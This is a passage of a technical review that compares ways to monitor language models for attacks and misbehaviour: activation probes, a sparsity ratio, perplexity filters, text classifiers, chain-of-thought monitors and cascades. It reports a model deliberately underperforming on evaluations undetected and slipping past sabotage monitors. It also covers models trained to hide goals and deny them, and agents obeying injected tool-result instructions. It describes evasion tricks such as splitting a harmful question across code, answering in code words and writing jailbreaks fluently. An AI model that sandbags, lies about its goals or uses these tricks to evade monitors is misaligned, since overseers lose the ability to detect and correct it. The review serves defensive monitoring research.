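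Cunningham, Wei and colleagues later built a production system around a linear probe that uses every layer of the model. During training, they smoothed the probe's output over 16 tokens and gave most weight to the tokens where its harm scores were highest. Dangerous conversations often begin harmlessly, and this weighting avoids penalizing the probe for scoring the opening as harmless. On about 7,000 exchanges from people paid to break such safeguards, the probe nearly matched a classifier fine-tuned from Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. However, it flagged more harmless scientific requests.

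Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026) report in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* that Google has added probes that detect cyberattack requests to the public version of Gemini. Their main difficulty was handling long prompts. They trained most probes on short prompts and tested them on prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens, mostly computer code, some containing an attack request. They also had Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrite attack requests as stories.

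| Monitor | Long attacks missed | Long harmless prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 14.2% |
| Attention probe, weighted average over tokens | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% |
| Attention probe, highest ten-token window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, asked to classify the prompt | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% |

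A 500-token attack makes up less than 0.06 per cent of a 900,000-token prompt, so averaging over all tokens hides it. Taking the maximum over all tokens catches the attack but also flags any harmless token with an unusually high value. A sparsity ratio has the same problem, and it also has no learned weights to pick out the tokens that matter. The ten-token windows worked because a trained probe already gave most harmless tokens low scores.

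The disguised attacks remained a problem for every method, and Kramár and colleagues do not claim that their probes withstand attackers who adapt to them. They trained each probe from 100 random starting points and kept the best, but this helped less than a tenth as much as choosing a better way to combine the tokens.

Neither company's published design includes a sparsity ratio. The parts that examine activations are trained probes. Both companies had a strong incentive to find monitors that need little compute, and both chose methods that use labels. This is only modest evidence against the ratio, because companies do not publish everything they run.

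### Probes against unfamiliar harms

Hollinsworth and colleagues offer the best evidence against the usual objection to probes, which is that labels tie them to harms somebody has already seen. They trained their probes mostly on simple conversations in which an assistant contradicts a fact stated earlier, then denies or admits doing so. They tested the probes on agents, which are models that use software tools over many steps. The agents had an ordinary task and secret instructions to do something else as well. After each step, the researchers appended a question, such as whether the agent had done anything the user did not ask for, and compared the probe's scores for the answers "Yes" and "No".

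On SHADE-Arena, one collection of such tasks, the best probe had an AUROC of 0.987 and the best text monitor 0.977. On BashArena, another collection, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976. The gap was larger at strict thresholds. At a false-alarm rate of 1 per cent, a probe on the largest Qwen3.5 model caught 25 to 28 percentage points more of the sabotage steps than Kimi K3, an open model acting as text monitor. These thresholds were set on the test data, so an operator should expect somewhat worse results.

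The comparison also favours the probes because they could draw on more information. The text monitors received the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt, while the activations could reflect everything in the agent's context. The appended question also named the kind of misbehaviour, which gave the probes some information about what to detect.

*What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* found that a direction fitted to detect rule-breaking worked on new scenarios but not on a different genre of rules. Even when a probe ranks new cases well, its threshold may fail. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) monitored an agent that read tool results containing malicious instructions. A probe distinguished the runs in which the agent obeyed from the others with an AUROC of 0.92, but at a threshold fixed in advance for 5 per cent false alarms, it caught none of the 38 cases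 that contained a run in which the agent obeyed.

Part of the reason is how Gao counted false alarms. Each case comprised ten attempts at the same task, and an alarm on any safe attempt counted against the whole case, so the threshold had to be very strict. Two other monitors in the same test had a target false alarm rate of 10 per cent of cases but reached 19 and 20 per cent. Gao had planned for at least 40 unsafe cases and treats the result as provisional. Still, labels improve a monitor's score but evidently don't solve the calibration problem that a sparsity ratio also has, which is that future traffic may differ from the traffic used to set the threshold.

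### Perplexity filters and text classifiers

The oldest output monitors are close relatives of the sparsity ratio. Perplexity measures how badly a model predicts a text:

perplexity = exp(−average of ln p), where p is the probability the model gave to each token

Three tokens with probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8 have a perplexity of 4, as if the model had chosen among four equally likely tokens each time. A perplexity filter rejects prompts whose perplexity is above some threshold. It needs no labels, reduces each prompt to one number, and can use probabilities the model already computes. Such filters were an early response to jailbreaks that append apparent nonsense to a harmful request.

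They also share the ratio's difficulties. If a prompt has 100 ordinary tokens with a perplexity of 20 and a nonsense string of 20 tokens with a perplexity of 10,000, the whole prompt has a perplexity of only 56. Computing perplexity in short windows fixes this, but then chemical names, typing errors and unusual code also stand out. Attackers can avoid the filter by writing fluently, since a role-play story can be as predictable as any other story. ONION, the word-removing defence described earlier, had both faults in Zhou and colleagues' tests.

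Text classifiers respond to a text's meaning rather than its predictability, so attackers try to hide the meaning. Cunningham, Wei and colleagues describe two ways to evade a system that checks the prompt and the answer separately. An attacker can split a harmful question across several functions in a computer program and ask the model to reassemble it. An attacker can also have the model answer in code words, for example by calling reagents food flavourings, so that the answer looks harmless without the prompt. Both tricks make the model less accurate. On a test of difficult science questions, Claude Opus 4's accuracy fell from 74 per cent to 32 per cent under one attack that combined the two, and to 49 per cent under another.

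Their remedy was a classifier that judges the answer together with the prompt. People trying to break the new system found 2 serious vulnerabilities in 226,000 attempts, compared with 13 in 695,000 for the old one. The rate fell by about half, but with only two vulnerabilities found, much of that drop could be due to chance. The new classifier also cost 50 per cent more to run.

Activations may help with hidden meanings because the model has to work out the real question before it can answer. In line with this, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues found that errors were more independent between a probe and a text classifier than between two text classifiers. Averaging the probe's score with a small classifier's stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two classifiers, although the probe used almost no compute.

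### Chain-of-thought monitors

Many current models write out their reasoning before they answer or act. A monitor that reads this chain of thought can catch a plan before the model carries it out, even one that nobody anticipated, because the model describes it in words. This kind of monitoring depends on the model continuing to write down the relevant reasoning.

OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on 3 September with the release of GPT-6 Astra, states that Astra is harder to monitor in this way than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra has more control over what appears in its chain of thought and is less likely to include incriminating information there. When testers pushed it to evade monitoring, it could deliberately underperform on evaluations without being detected, and it sometimes got past OpenAI's internal monitors on sabotage tasks.

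OpenAI qualifies the warning, noting that the evidence of evasion comes largely from tests that instructed the model to evade. Astra also violated safety restrictions less often than Sol overall, and OpenAI found no sign of hidden messages in innocent-looking reasoning. But the decline extends beyond a few contrived cases. The model's system card, as quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*, reports lower monitorability than Sol at most output lengths. *Astra is hard to monitor*, a LessWrong post, quotes the card's definition of monitorability, which concerns how much incriminating information the chain of thought contains when the model misbehaves.

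Future model designs could widen the gap. According to Fortune (2026), several safety researchers were alarmed that Astra uses looped transformers, which pass activations through the same layers repeatedly before producing a token. They were less worried about Astra itself than that it could lead other companies to build models whose reasoning never appears as text. An activation monitor could still measure vectors in such a model, though it would probably need separate normal values for each pass through the loop.

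OpenAI concludes that developers need auditing methods beyond the chain of thought. This is an argument for measuring activations, but not specifically their sparsity.

### When the text looks ordinary

Hollinsworth and colleagues provide the clearest example of what activations can add. They used versions of a Qwen model that they or others had trained to pursue a hidden goal and deny having it. Two such versions can deny the same goal in the same words, one truthfully and the other falsely, so a monitor that has only the text can't tell them apart. A probe separated the false denials from the honest ones with an AUROC of 0.995. At its threshold, it flagged 94 per cent of the false denials and 3 per cent of the honest ones.

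This is compatible with a theorem in Gao's paper. For a fixed model, the activations follow from the input, so a monitor with the complete input and unlimited computing power gains nothing from them. In practice, activations can still help when a monitor lacks part of the input, such as the system prompt, or lacks the computing power to extract what the model has already computed. They can also help when the relevant difference lies in the model's weights, as it does with the two denials.

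Hollinsworth and colleagues also asked each model whether it had answered truthfully and compared the probabilities it gave to admitting and denying the lie. Across eight models with hidden goals, this comparison had a median AUROC of 0.913, while the activation probe's was 0.908. A monitor with access to token probabilities could therefore have done about as well without reading the activations, even when the model's text did not reveal the lie.

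The probe also performed poorly in some settings. Its AUROC was 0.63 on a model trained to underperform at mathematics. Another model promoted a fictional company to business customers only. The probe detected its false denials to those customers but hardly any of its denials to other users. A monitor can only detect what the model's current state contains, and the model may not have represented the goal as its own when talking to other users.

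A sparsity ratio would distinguish the two denials only if lying changed how concentrated the activation vector is. Jin and colleagues leave open whether falsehoods make vectors more or less sparse. A probe doesn't depend on such a change, since it can use any direction that separates its examples.

### What a flag tells the operator

If the ratio at layer 24 is three standard deviations below normal for a request, the operator learns only that the vector is unusually concentrated. The cause could be an attack, a hard mathematics problem, a stray heading or a new customer who writes in Japanese. Inspecting the largest coordinates rarely helps, because most coordinates don't correspond to anything recognisable.

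A probe's flag is more specific because it means that the activations resemble those of, for example, requests about biological weapons. It does not identify the passage responsible unless the probe scores each token. SAE detectors can list the features that changed most, which a reviewer can check if the features have clear meanings. A text monitor can quote the suspicious line and state which rule it breaks. Its explanation may be wrong, but a person can check it against the transcript.

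The difference affects how much work each alarm causes. If a reviewer needs two minutes to judge a quoted line and ten to search a whole conversation for an unknown fault, the same number of false alarms takes five times as long to review with the ratio. An operator can also easily defend blocking a customer for a quoted request, but not for a low sparsity ratio. An internal statistic is therefore better suited to deciding which conversations to examine more closely.

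### Cascades

A cascade is the two-stage arrangement described earlier, in which an expensive monitor examines only what a cheap one flags. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues write the cost per request as

total cost = cost of first stage + f · cost of second stage

where f is the fraction of harmless requests that the first stage passes on. Harmful requests are too rare to affect the total. With a first stage that costs almost nothing and an f of 5 per cent, the cascade costs a twentieth as much as applying the second monitor to everything.

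Any first stage that takes little compute gives the same saving, even a random sample, so the choice depends on how many harmful requests each one misses. Suppose a service receives a million requests, 100 of them harmful, and the second stage catches 90 per cent of the harmful requests it examines. The table uses detection rates of 94 per cent for the probe and 62 per cent for the SAE detector, the averages that Chen and colleagues found on five models. The figures for the sparsity ratio are based on an assumed shift of half a standard deviation in a known direction.

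| First stage | Requests examined by second stage | Harmful requests passed on | Harmful requests caught | Missed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000,000 | 100 | 90 | 10 |
| Supervised probe | about 50,000 | 94 | 85 | 15 |
| Unsupervised SAE detector | about 50,000 | 62 | 56 | 44 |
| Sparsity ratio | about 50,000 | 13 | 12 | 88 |
| Random sample | 50,000 | 5 | 4 or 5 | 95 or 96 |

The probe saves 95 per cent of the cost and misses five more harmful requests. The ratio saves as much but misses nearly nine in ten harmful requests. To forward 94 harmful requests, as the probe does, the ratio would need a threshold so low that it also forwarded 85 per cent of the harmless ones, which would eliminate most of the saving. The ratio would become useful if attacks shifted it further. With a shift of three standard deviations, it would forward 91 harmful requests at the original threshold, but none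 of the experiments described so far found a shift that large for attacks.

The table assumes that the two stages' errors are independent. If the same requests are difficult for both stages, the second stage catches more than 90 per cent of the easy ones that reach it, and the cascade misses fewer requests than the table suggests. If an attacker finds a way past the first stage, the request never reaches the second, however accurate that stage is. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warn that this makes a weak first stage riskier in practice than it looks on a fixed test set.

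Published cascades reduce the risk by using the first score both to decide which exchanges to pass on and to calculate the final score. In Anthropic's system, the probe passed on about 5.5 per cent of exchanges to a text classifier during a month of trial operation on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5. The final score for those exchanges was 0.55 times the probe's output plus 0.45 times the text classifier's. The system refused 0.05 per cent of requests and needed about a fortieth of the computation of a single large classifier. People trying to break it found one serious vulnerability in about 198,000 attempts. The paper contrasts the refusal rate with 0.38 per cent for an earlier system, but it also reports 0.036 per cent for a cascade without probes, so the probes reduced the computation needed rather than the number of refusals.

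Google's cascade has two thresholds. Prompts that score below the lower one pass, those above the upper one count as attacks, and Gemini 2.5 Flash classifies only those in between. Kramár and colleagues found that such a cascade could have a slightly lower error than Flash alone at about a fiftieth of the cost, although the uncertainties overlap. According to Cunningham, Wei and colleagues, OpenAI's biology safeguards begin with a fast classifier that only decides whether a conversation is about biology.

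According to OpenAI's *Safety overview*, the company monitors all use of Astra that involves tools, at what it calls significant compute cost. A first stage that needs little compute would reduce that cost by passing only some actions to the second stage, but every harmful action it failed to pass on would go unexamined.

A sparsity ratio could still be useful alongside a probe if the two make different errors. This is simple to test because the ratio adds only one input to the probe. An engineer can train the first-stage probe with and without the ratio, set both thresholds to give the same false-alarm rate, and count how many more attacks of types not in the training data reach the second stage when the ratio is included.
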